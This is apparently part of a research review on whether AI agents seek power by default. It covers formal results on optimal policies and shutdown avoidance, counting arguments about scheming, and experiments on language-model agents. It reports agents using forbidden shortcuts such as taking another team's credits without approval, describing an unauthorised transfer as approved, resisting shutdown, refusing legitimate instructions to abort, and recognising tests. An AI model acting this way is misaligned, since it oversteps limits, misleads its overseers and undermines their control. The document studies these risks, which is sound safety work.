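
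If the designers care mostly about parcels and floors, each of the two goals that rank stopping first might have probability 0.05, and each of the other four 0.225. The optimal robot then keeps running with probability 0.9. The table applies both weightings to some of the decision rules from Proposition A.11.

| Rule | Equal weights | Stopping usually ranked first | Stopping rarely ranked first |
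|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.667 | 0.205 | 0.898 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.725 |
| Random | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Anti-optimal | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.550 |

The robot's skill changes the average when the weights are unequal, but not when they are equal. The optimal robot is much easier to switch off than the random one if the designers usually succeed in ranking stopping first, and harder if they rarely do.

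We can also work out how uneven the weights must be to reverse the forecast. If a procedure is retargetable $n$ times over from $A$ to $B$, each goal that favours $A$ has $n$ partners of its own that favour $B$. Suppose that no goal favouring $A$ is more than $r$ times as probable as any of its partners. Adding up the probabilities then gives

$$P(\text{goal favours } B) \ge \frac{n}{r}\, P(\text{goal favours } A).$$

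For the robot whose designers usually rank stopping first, $n$ is 2 and $r$ is $0.4/0.05 = 8$. The bound is one quarter, which equals the ratio of 0.2 to 0.8. With a thousand running outcomes, the same eightfold bias would still give odds of at least 125 to 1 in favour of running. Having more options therefore makes the forecast more robust, provided that each outcome is one that a goal could plausibly rank first.

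### Whether the agent is lucky

Thorstad objects that reshuffled goals are "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, he gives the eight states the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where shutdown is worth 3, the two further states in the left room are worth 2 each, and those in the right room are worth 1 each. This agent prefers to shut down. If the 3 and one of the 1s are swapped, it prefers the right room.

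For a patient agent, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of the 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these values, or about 19 per cent. But someone who knows that the agent's values are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) can ignore this figure and predict that it will shut down. Turner and colleagues correctly note that their results also apply when we know exactly which reward function an agent will optimise, but the results then describe the other members of that function's orbit.

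Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the theorems is that an agent whose values don't lead it to avoid shutdown is lucky. Slightly different training could easily have rearranged its values so that it does, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He objects that this doesn't follow, using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but that doesn't show he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping ranks first in only 6 of the 24 rearrangements. Adding more crimes to the list would lower that share further without making him any more likely to commit one.

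A count of possible goals does not by itself predict what one system will do, because which values an agent could easily have had depends on how it acquired them. Thorstad points out that the theorems don't model how agents acquire values. But the example of old ladies is persuasive because we already know a lot about how people come to care about them. Thorstad also claims that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. He reports that GPT-4o, a language model, refused for sensible moral reasons when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that a model can state such reasons, but it is weak evidence about what an agent does when it has the power to act.

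### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

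Bostrom's thesis infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things are useful for many goals. Thorstad agrees that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also distinguishes usefulness from pursuit. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The same distinction appears in Turner's formalism. For the student choosing between college and trade school, the option with the most POWER is usually not the best one.

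The theorems about optimal policies apply in a limited sense to what an agent will pursue, and not only to what would be useful to it, because they concern what is best for the agent once all the downsides in the model are counted. But they cover only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. A robot could avoid its off switch just to go on sorting parcels. Thorstad adds that an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales can also seek POWER, in the sense of being better able to achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the result extends to taking resources from people, and Thorstad finds little argument for that conjecture.

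### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would then tend to do. He uses a number to represent how much the agent values each way the world could turn out, and places three conditions on the probabilities of these numbers: each world has the same expected value, the probabilities are symmetric around that value, and learning how much the agent values some worlds gives no information about how much it values the others.

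Under these conditions, for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one (Proposition 3). This is consistent with the result that a patient robot keeps running for two-thirds of goals, because Proposition 3 compares acts with fixed consequences. Stopping beats sorting in three of the six reshufflings, as we would expect from Gallow's result. Going through a door has no fixed consequence if the robot then chooses between sorting and sweeping, because its choice depends on its goal. For sequences of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which is his counterpart to the theorem about open options.

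He finds another bias when there are three or more acts. If the values are normally distributed, an act is more likely to be the best one if it leaves less to chance (Proposition 4). The agent's expected utility for an act is an average over the worlds the act might bring about, and averaging brings it closer to the middle. Its spread is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

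where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs act $A$. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds. A wider spread makes an act more likely to come first, and also more likely to come last. If an agent chooses between one certain act and two coin tosses, all leading to different worlds, the certain act is best with a probability of about 37 per cent and each coin toss with about 32 per cent. The bias is real but small. Gallow also proves that when each of $n$ acts leads to different worlds, every act has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

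The last bias Gallow finds is towards preserving one's own desires, which is on Bostrom's list. He finds none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than killing it, so the bias against chance could even work against survival. When a reader of a draft described a particular decision, Gallow replied that the biases towards later choices and against chance would conflict there, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

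The independence assumption is hard to defend as a description of real goals. An agent that wants parcels sorted will put about the same value on thousands of worlds that differ only in the weather. The orbit theorems don't assume independence, but reshuffling has much the same effect. Gallow asks people who dislike his distribution which one they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who claims that power-seeking is the default, since that claim depends on a distribution. It has less force against Thorstad, who doubts that we can make a forecast without knowing more about the agent.

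### What ignorance about goals can and cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about goals. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. Every reshuffling of a utility function is as likely as the original, the distribution excludes no region of possible utility functions, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The first condition expresses equal weighting within each orbit as a probability, and Tarsney adopts it to represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals.

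He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of situations, such as a ranking by power. In each definition, a random agent chooses between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked situation.

- Under weak convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one.
- Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one.
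- Under absolute convergence, it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

The strength of the convergence depends on what "more power" means. Suppose one room allows the robot only to sort, and another allows it to sort or sweep. If the robot breaks ties at random, it always chooses the second room when it prefers sweeping and does so half the time when it prefers sorting. If the two preferences are equally likely, it chooses the second room three-quarters of the time. Gaining options while losing none is therefore strictly convergent, but not absolutely convergent. Convergence is absolute if the agent gains something whatever it wants. For example, extra computing power might raise the highest probability an agent can give to whichever of three outcomes it chooses from 0.5 to 0.8, with the remainder split equally between the other two. Every agent that isn't indifferent between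 all three outcomes would choose the extra power.

In real choices, gaining some options usually means giving up others, so Tarsney also compares sets of options after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. In general this gives only weak convergence, but the convergence is strict if the relabelled smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one.

No ranking that is convergent even in the weak sense can cover every pair of situations (Proposition 5). Tarsney's proof uses a pair of situations, illustrated here with four outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

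| Agent's utilities, in any order | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Ruling out an outcome is better under all four reshufflings of the easy-to-please goal, and raising one is better under all four reshufflings of the hard-to-please goal. So neither situation is better for "most" goals, since each is worse for every goal in one of the orbits. Weighting goals equally within each orbit doesn't settle which situation is better, because that depends on how probable each type of goal is. If the four utilities are independent uniform draws, each situation is better exactly half the time. If we expect the agent to find nearly every outcome worthless, we should expect it to raise one.

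#### Near-absolute power

The prediction improves when an agent has a chance to gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can do anything it could do in any other situation, so no expected-utility maximiser does better without it, however easily its goals are satisfied. Small changes in the probabilities of outcomes change expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

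An agent may accept considerable risk to gain power. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent expects $v$ if it doesn't try. It will try if its chance of success is greater than $v$. An agent that expects 0.3 will try if its chance is above 30 per cent, while one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. The agent's goal therefore still matters, because it determines how satisfied the agent is with its present prospects. Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for prediction in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power has serious drawbacks.

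Seeking power also need not disempower anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with any suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others when they want different things and won't defer to one another, as might happen between an agent with unusual goals and the people around it.

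These results assume an agent that maximises expected utility. A Boltzmann chooser with no prior would also tend to choose near-absolute power, and this tendency would grow with the difference in value. A policy made of fixed habits would respond to an opportunity to gain such power only if training had already given it a suitable habit.

### When counting fails in machine learning

In one case from machine learning, a simple count of possibilities predicts very badly. That case is the main example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 AI Optimists essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. The essay criticises a different argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined. That argument holds that training is likely to produce schemers, systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later, because many possible goals would lead a system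 to scheme and few would not.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet trained networks do generalise. By rewarding networks for poor results on held-out data, researchers have also found networks that don't generalise, and these are close to the ones that training usually produces. Training therefore strongly favours some functions over others that fit the examples equally well.

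Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. They argue that its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In Pac-Man, for example, the principle gives a lower chance of surviving if we count death by each ghost as a separate ending than if we count all deaths as one.

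Critics in the comments, following the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They argued that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones, so counting settings does predict generalisation. One critic argued that under every reasonable weighting, most goals would still differ from human values. Another commenter questioned whether counting goals is informative once some goals are far more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

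Both sides accept that possible goals don't all deserve the same weight, which matters for the power-seeking theorems. If training halves the probability of a goal for every extra bit needed to describe it, a goal that takes ten fewer bits to describe is 1,024 times as probable, enough to offset a thousand-to-one majority in the number of goals. Nobody knows whether this would favour running or stopping, since that depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent.

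Belrose and Pope also question whether a system has a goal we could count. On their view, a trained network has many habits that different situations activate, and "goal" is a label people give to the pattern. If that is right, we can count only the possible training rewards, and the weight each one gets depends on what engineers do.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" goes further than its evidence allows when it puts the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Good results on new addition problems don't show how a system will behave when it is first able to prevent its own shutdown. The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin generalised in a way nobody wanted. But a commenter pointed out that randomising the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, although many other odd rules would also have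 fitted those episodes.

### When the count is a fair guide

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form of such an argument as the claim that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. With this proviso, the count is a reasonable place to start. If we knew only that the robot's goal was one of the six, and had no reason to think any of them more likely, two-to-one odds in favor of running would be fair.

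Evidence about the robot should then change those odds. Suppose a robot whose goal favours stopping always passes a shutdown test, and one whose goal favours running passes one time in ten. After one pass, the probability that the robot's goal favours stopping rises from 33 to 83 per cent. If the odds had started at a thousand to one in favour of running, the same pass would raise it only to about 1 per cent. So the starting count can matter a lot when there is little evidence. Tarsney makes a related point about the first superintelligent agent. He thinks a 50 per cent chance that it has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that the goals of real agents will be anything like random.

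The count can also give the actual frequency of a behaviour. If a company draws one of the six goals at random each morning and gives it to an optimal robot, the robot will keep running on about two-thirds of days. Turner and colleagues describe their distribution over reward functions as a set of beliefs about what an agent will optimise, but it could also describe a real mix of tasks. Each goal is then weighted by how often it is assigned, so if 80 per cent of the company's tasks rank stopping first, the robot will run on only 20 per cent of days.

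Counting possible goals helps predict what a robot will do only if the robot responds to each new goal. A company that has a single network with a fixed habit will learn more by testing that network than by counting goals.

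## Which assumptions hold for language-model agents acting step by step

A language-model agent falls between a robot that responds to every new goal and a network with one fixed behaviour. Its behaviour depends on both its weights, which stay the same between jobs, and the new written instruction that begins each job.

A language-model agent works in a loop. A surrounding program, called a harness, gives the model a transcript that begins with the operator's standing instructions and the user's request. The model returns text, a tool call (a request to run a command, open a web page or send a message), or both. The harness carries out any call, adds the result to the transcript and gives the longer transcript back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit.

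In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) used a loop of this kind to study agents that look after a Linux computer. At each turn the model returned a command, a note of its reasoning and a flag showing whether it had finished. With up to 25 turns per task, it did ten tasks in one continuous conversation, so its earlier successes and failures stayed in the transcript.

### The loop in the theorems' terms

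Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, describe the agent's step-by-step loop as a Markov decision process. The state is the condition of the environment, such as everything stored on the computer, but the model reads only text that describes part of it. The policy gives each action a probability that depends on the state and on the prompt, which can include memories and the model's earlier written reasoning.

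The 2021 theorems assume the agent always knows its state, but an agent managing a computer knows only what it has read. Theorem 3.6 does not need that assumption, but it takes experiments to show whether a language model's choices meet the theorem's conditions.

It makes sense to count as outcomes only the differences that an instruction or a learned goal could reflect, such as whether the job is done, whose money paid for it, what the agent can still access and whether it is still running. If the state instead included the whole transcript along with the condition of the computer, every sequence of commands would end in a different state, because a transcript only grows. The same happens with goals over whole histories. The natural unit of action is a complete tool call rather than a token, because nothing outside the transcript changes until the harness carries out a call.

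The targeting parameter could be either the reward engineers choose when they train the model or the instruction users choose when they run it. Let $f(A \mid r, i)$ be the probability that the agent ends in outcome set $A$ after training with reward $r$ and receiving instruction $i$. We can reshuffle $i$ with $r$ fixed on one trained model, but reshuffling $r$ with $i$ fixed requires a new training run each time. A result that holds for most instructions need not hold for most rewards, and vice versa.

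We also have to decide what it means to reshuffle an instruction, since an instruction isn't a list of numbers. Suppose it names one of three outcomes: stop, sort or sweep. Swapping two names then turns one instruction into another. An obedient agent stops under one instruction and keeps running under the other two, so most instructions lead it to keep running. It is retargetable from stopping to running in two ways, by swapping "stop" with "sort" or with "sweep".

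An agent that stops whenever somebody asks it to is not alarming, even if most instructions lead it to keep working, because that only means most of them ask for work. The worrying agent is one that is given a task such as sorting and also prevents anyone from stopping it, or ignores limits they have set. Retargetability over instructions doesn't predict this behaviour, which could arise if the agent treated its task as a goal to achieve by any means, or if training had given it another goal that the instruction doesn't replace. Real instructions usually combine a task with limits, so a useful test is to see which one the agent follows when they conflict.

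Applying the theorems to such an agent takes five assumptions:

1. Its choices depend on the outcomes they lead to, and not only on the next step.
2. A change of instruction redirects it equally well towards any of the outcomes. (Theorem 3.6 needs this only in one direction, from the smaller set to the larger.)
3. Habits from pretraining and safety training don't outweigh the instruction.
4. It is competent enough to reach the larger set of outcomes.
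5. It behaves in the same way when the wording changes and the task does not.

### Choices that follow outcomes

Because the output format doesn't reveal how far ahead a language model looks, several groups have searched for plans inside the network. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it represents a later word or idea internally, and that representation both causes the word or idea to appear and shapes the text before it. In their example, a model that is going to write "accountant" first writes "an" rather than "a". In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

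*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two grades of evidence for planning. Probing checks whether the network's internal activity contains information about a future word. Activation patching replaces some of that activity and checks whether the output changes, which shows whether the model uses the information. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on a rhyming task for which earlier researchers had found Claude planning backwards from the rhyme. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far models plan ahead depends on the task, and that predictions draw most on recent computation.

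These studies concern rhymes, grammar and path-finding in text. Preparing for a word several tokens ahead is very different from choosing a command because of what it will make possible ten commands later. Even an agent that doesn't plan internally can write a plan into its transcript and follow it.

We can learn more about agents from experiments on their behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks that a remote assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was running short of money. The official procedure was to request a budget extension, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The study ran each model three times on each of eight versions of every task, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program inspected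 the system to see whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had used the shortcut, so the main result doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the count for each version, out of 210 runs each. Some of the counts come directly from the paper, and the rest follow from its reported differences and total.

| Version of the task | Runs with shortcut | Rate |
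|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with a vaguely worded policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

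In the two versions that permitted the shortcut, agents used it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This is the clearest sign that their choices depend on outcomes. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37.

However, this shows only that agents respond to what helps finish the present task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and judged that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts in service of the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. A learned rule such as "if one tool fails, try another" would produce much the same pattern without any planning ahead. To distinguish such a rule from planning, researchers would have to vary the number of steps between the shortcut and its benefit, which is the distance $L$ in the horizon formula for short-sighted agents.

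Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is weak evidence against outcome-tracking. When the official route was open, agents completed the task by that route in 95.7 per cent of valid runs, so an agent that cared only about finishing had little reason to take the shortcut, however much finishing mattered. None of the eight versions raises the stakes while the official route is blocked, which would be a more informative test.

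### Redirecting the agent by instruction

Short pieces of text can greatly change a language model's behaviour. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested this with InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues. It has 76 scenarios in six categories, including deception and avoiding shutdown. The model writes a response to each scenario, and another model judges whether the response proposes or endorses such behaviour. Hoscilowicz added one of two suffixes to every prompt, either encouraging the model to preserve its ability to act and complete its objective or requiring it to be transparent and accept being overridden.

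The table shows the percentage of valid responses with such behaviour in six versions of Qwen3. The developers only pretrained the Base versions, trained the Instruct versions further to follow instructions, and optimised the Thinking versions for longer reasoning.

| Qwen3 version | Encouraging suffix | Forbidding suffix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9 | 23.5 | 42.4 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8 | 4.2 | 67.6 |
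| 4B Thinking | 81.7 | 9.9 | 71.8 |
| 30B Base | 60.0 | 25.4 | 34.7 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7 | 2.8 | 78.9 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2 | 4.2 | 69.0 |

The versions with further training respond much more strongly to the suffix than the Base versions do. Much of the difference comes from the forbidding suffix, which Base versions follow less reliably. Part of the drop with the forbidding suffix comes from refusals, as the 30B Instruct version declined to answer about a fifth of the scenarios on safety grounds.

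These results show that instructions matter, but they don't test retargetability in the theorems' sense. The suffixes name the behaviour that the judge scores, so a model that obeys them will score high with one and low with the other. The theorems' reshuffling would change only which outcome the task favours, without mentioning the behaviour. Hoscilowicz also compared the two suffixes only with each other, so the figures don't show how the models behave without a suffix.

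Azarm and colleagues found a similar contrast with agents that can act. In 40 control runs, they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and widen its role, and the judging model found power-seeking in every run. Without such prompts, it found power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of 2,800 tasks across seven models. The control runs show that the judge can recognise blatant cases and that this agent will seek power on request. They don't show whether the agent seeks power when power would be useful but nobody has asked it to.

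None of these experiments ran a proper test, which would list several outcomes the agent can bring about, including stopping, and put each in turn into the same instruction. Three outcomes would give a three-by-three table of probabilities, with a row for each instruction and a column for each outcome. If the agent follows instructions symmetrically, the diagonal entries are about equal to each other, and so are the off-diagonal entries. If it stops 99 per cent of the time when told to stop, but sorts only 60 per cent of the time when told to sort, training has made some outcomes easier to select than others. The theorem might still apply, but counting outcomes would no longer predict the agent's average behaviour.

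Instructions can also conflict over time. Azarm and colleagues found that three of the seven models often refused a legitimate instruction to abandon their task midway, each giving its own reasons for doubting that the instruction was genuine. That may reflect caution about unverified messages more than attachment to the first task. Either way, it complicates the mapping, because the theorems fix the targeting parameter before the agent acts, whereas a deployed agent receives several instructions and has to decide which to follow.

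### Habits from pretraining and safety training

A strong prior in favour of stopping can outweigh the goal, as the warehouse robot showed. In *Instrumental Choices*, the corresponding prior is a learned reluctance to break the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut in 168 runs each, even when there was no other way to finish. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that money was still short and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits when the same route was blocked.

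With the official route open, the pooled odds of an agent using a forbidden shortcut were 4 to 206. With the route blocked, they were 37 to 173, about eleven times higher. In the formula that combines a prior with a goal, both terms act on the logarithm of the odds, which rose by 2.4, from −3.9 to −1.5. At 0, agents would use the shortcut half the time. Needing the shortcut therefore had a large effect, but agents' habit of respecting limits still outweighed it in most cases.

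The pooled figure combines models with very different rates. Gemini 3 Flash used shortcuts in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while the other eight models together did so in 2.2 per cent. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the highest rates, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, so on those tasks the goal did outweigh the limit in most runs. The two models that never took a shortcut could still have a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

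A model's behavior can also change during training that has no obvious connection with power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran InstrumentalEval on 16 successive released versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training. The model was trained first on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards set by automatic checks, such as tests of program code.

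| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example responses | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 of the 76 scenarios lost the label and 3 gained it. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though the researchers tested only the first and last stages. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for the smaller model's fall, all below 0.05. If the figures are right, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't steadily increase this kind of response. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such rewards may narrow a model's behaviour towards solving the task, since a maths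 problem offers little reason to acquire resources.

The labels come from one judging model, GPT-4o, and the evidence that they are reliable is weak. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 per cent of responses on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate agreement. But GPT-4o labelled about 31.7 per cent of responses as instrumental, so a second judge that never used the label would have agreed with it 68.3 per cent of the time. At the first and last stages, the agreement equals the share of responses that GPT-4o did not label as instrumental, and the average gap between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score to three decimal places. Both results would follow if Gemini had scored every response at those stages 0. The rise and fall may therefore appear only when GPT-4o is the judge. Alparslan and colleagues recommend a check by human readers.

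### Reaching the larger set of options

An agent can be retargetable only among outcomes it can reach. Song and colleagues measure something close to this with effective empowerment, the average amount of information that an agent's action carries about a state it reaches some random number of steps later:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits, $a_t$ is the action in the current state $s_t$, and $s_*$ is the later state. If an agent goes left and right equally often, and each choice leads permanently to a different ending, its action carries one bit of information about the ending. If it always goes left, its action carries none, because an observer learns nothing from seeing it.

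This empowerment measure uses the agent's own policy, while POWER uses an optimal one. It also distinguishes responsive agents from the rule "always step left", which has zero empowerment at a fork no matter how many options lie on the right. Like retargetability, though, it doesn't show whether choices serve a goal, since an agent that chooses randomly at the fork also has one bit of empowerment.

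Song and colleagues estimated empowerment from transcripts and compared it with the reward agents earned. In web-browsing tasks, the two correlated closely in three of four domains (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but not in a shopping domain where the main difficulty was reasoning about prices. In one set of customer-service tasks, weaker models got higher empowerment estimates than stronger ones because their varied mistakes produced varied error messages. The estimate is therefore a fair guide to competence only when agents have some success at the task.

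Written reasoning accounted for much of the agents' influence. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a small grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Memory also mattered in a web environment where the agent had to log in before it could reach an administration panel. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its previous step, and it failed without that memory. The options behind the login existed in both cases, but they were in the agent's effective option set only when it had memory. A theorem that counts every option in the environment would overstate what the agent without memory could do, as it did for the DQN algorithm in Montezuma's Revenge.

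The newer models in *Instrumental Choices* had no such trouble with ordinary work, completing 1,454 of 1,470 valid runs when the official route was open. Completion rates in *SysAdmin* were lower, ranging from 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini in one condition to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

Low competence can also make an agent look restrained. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record in *SysAdmin*, with no confirmed power-seeking and hardly any cheating on tests. But it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never looked at the test files, so it seldom reached a point where cheating or seeking power would have helped. A more persistent version with the same habits might have behaved worse.

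Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts in this benchmark. The judge found it in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Part of the difference arises because every extra turn is another chance to do something the judge flags. If the chance per turn were constant, a rate of 1.0 per cent over four turns would become about 4.4 per cent over 18. The rest could come from difficulty, frustrated attempts or confusion, and Azarm and colleagues suspect hallucination in the Gemini model. They also note that ten short tasks may not give an agent enough time for extra control to become useful.

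### The same task in different words

In the theorems, only the targeting parameter varies. A language model also responds to phrasing, so its choice depends on both the goal $i$ and the wording $w$, written $f(A \mid i, w)$. We can still apply Theorem 3.6 to the average of $f$ over many wordings, but the conclusion then holds only for that average, and a particular wording may produce the opposite choice.

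In *Instrumental Choices*, a vaguely worded policy raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 14. This is partly a change in content, because a vague rule forbids less. The follow-up with the Gemini models is better evidence about wording. Reminding the agent of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18, and so did stating the policy's boundary in the prompt. Giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck had the same effect, although this changes its options as well as the text. The goal and the blocked route were the same throughout. With only 18 runs in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

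Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who found that the shutdown resistance reported in earlier work depended heavily on ambiguous instructions. They also cite Mia Hopman and colleagues, who found little scheming in realistic settings but much more after adding short passages that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative.

Other changes of wording had very little effect. Azarm and colleagues ran their tasks with and without a threat to terminate the agent for poor results, and with and without a warning that somebody would review its methods. The average rate of power-seeking was 2.0 per cent with neither, 1.0 per cent with the threat alone, and 2.14 per cent both with the warning alone and with the two combined. These differences are too small to interpret, because reliably telling a rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent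 takes about 1,100 independent runs per condition. *SysAdmin* has 700 tasks per condition, and many of them share a conversation, so they are not independent.

Alparslan and colleagues tested whether the tone of the InstrumentalEval prompts explained their results. Labels for harmful language, social benefit and human obstacles accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. They then removed the pattern that best predicted harmful language from the scores, and the average for every training stage stayed the same to three decimal places. Centring the scores before removing the pattern would guarantee this result, so the second check may have been unable to show an effect.

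Thorstad's two exchanges with GPT-4o are weak evidence here too, because each is a single reply to a single wording. One was about tumours and cancer research, and in the other the model declined to hoard keys in a game that rewards opening chests. What a model writes can also differ from what it does. In *Instrumental Choices*, some agents ended their work with claims that contradicted the record, such as describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

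Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they couldn't detect it when a model didn't express it.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

When an agent keeps an option it could have given up, there are at least four possible explanations. It may be following an instruction, perhaps a badly worded one. It may be imitating text in which machines or ambitious people behave this way. Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, so it does whatever seems necessary to finish. Or it may be pursuing an outcome beyond the task, for which the option is useful. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

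| Explanation | A forbidden step that the task requires | An option useless for this task but useful for others | More dramatic wording, same consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Leaves it | Leaves it | Little change |
| Imitating text | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Large change |
| Reward for finishing tasks | Takes it | Leaves it | Little change |
| Pursuing an outcome beyond the task | Takes it if the outcome benefits | Takes it | Little change |

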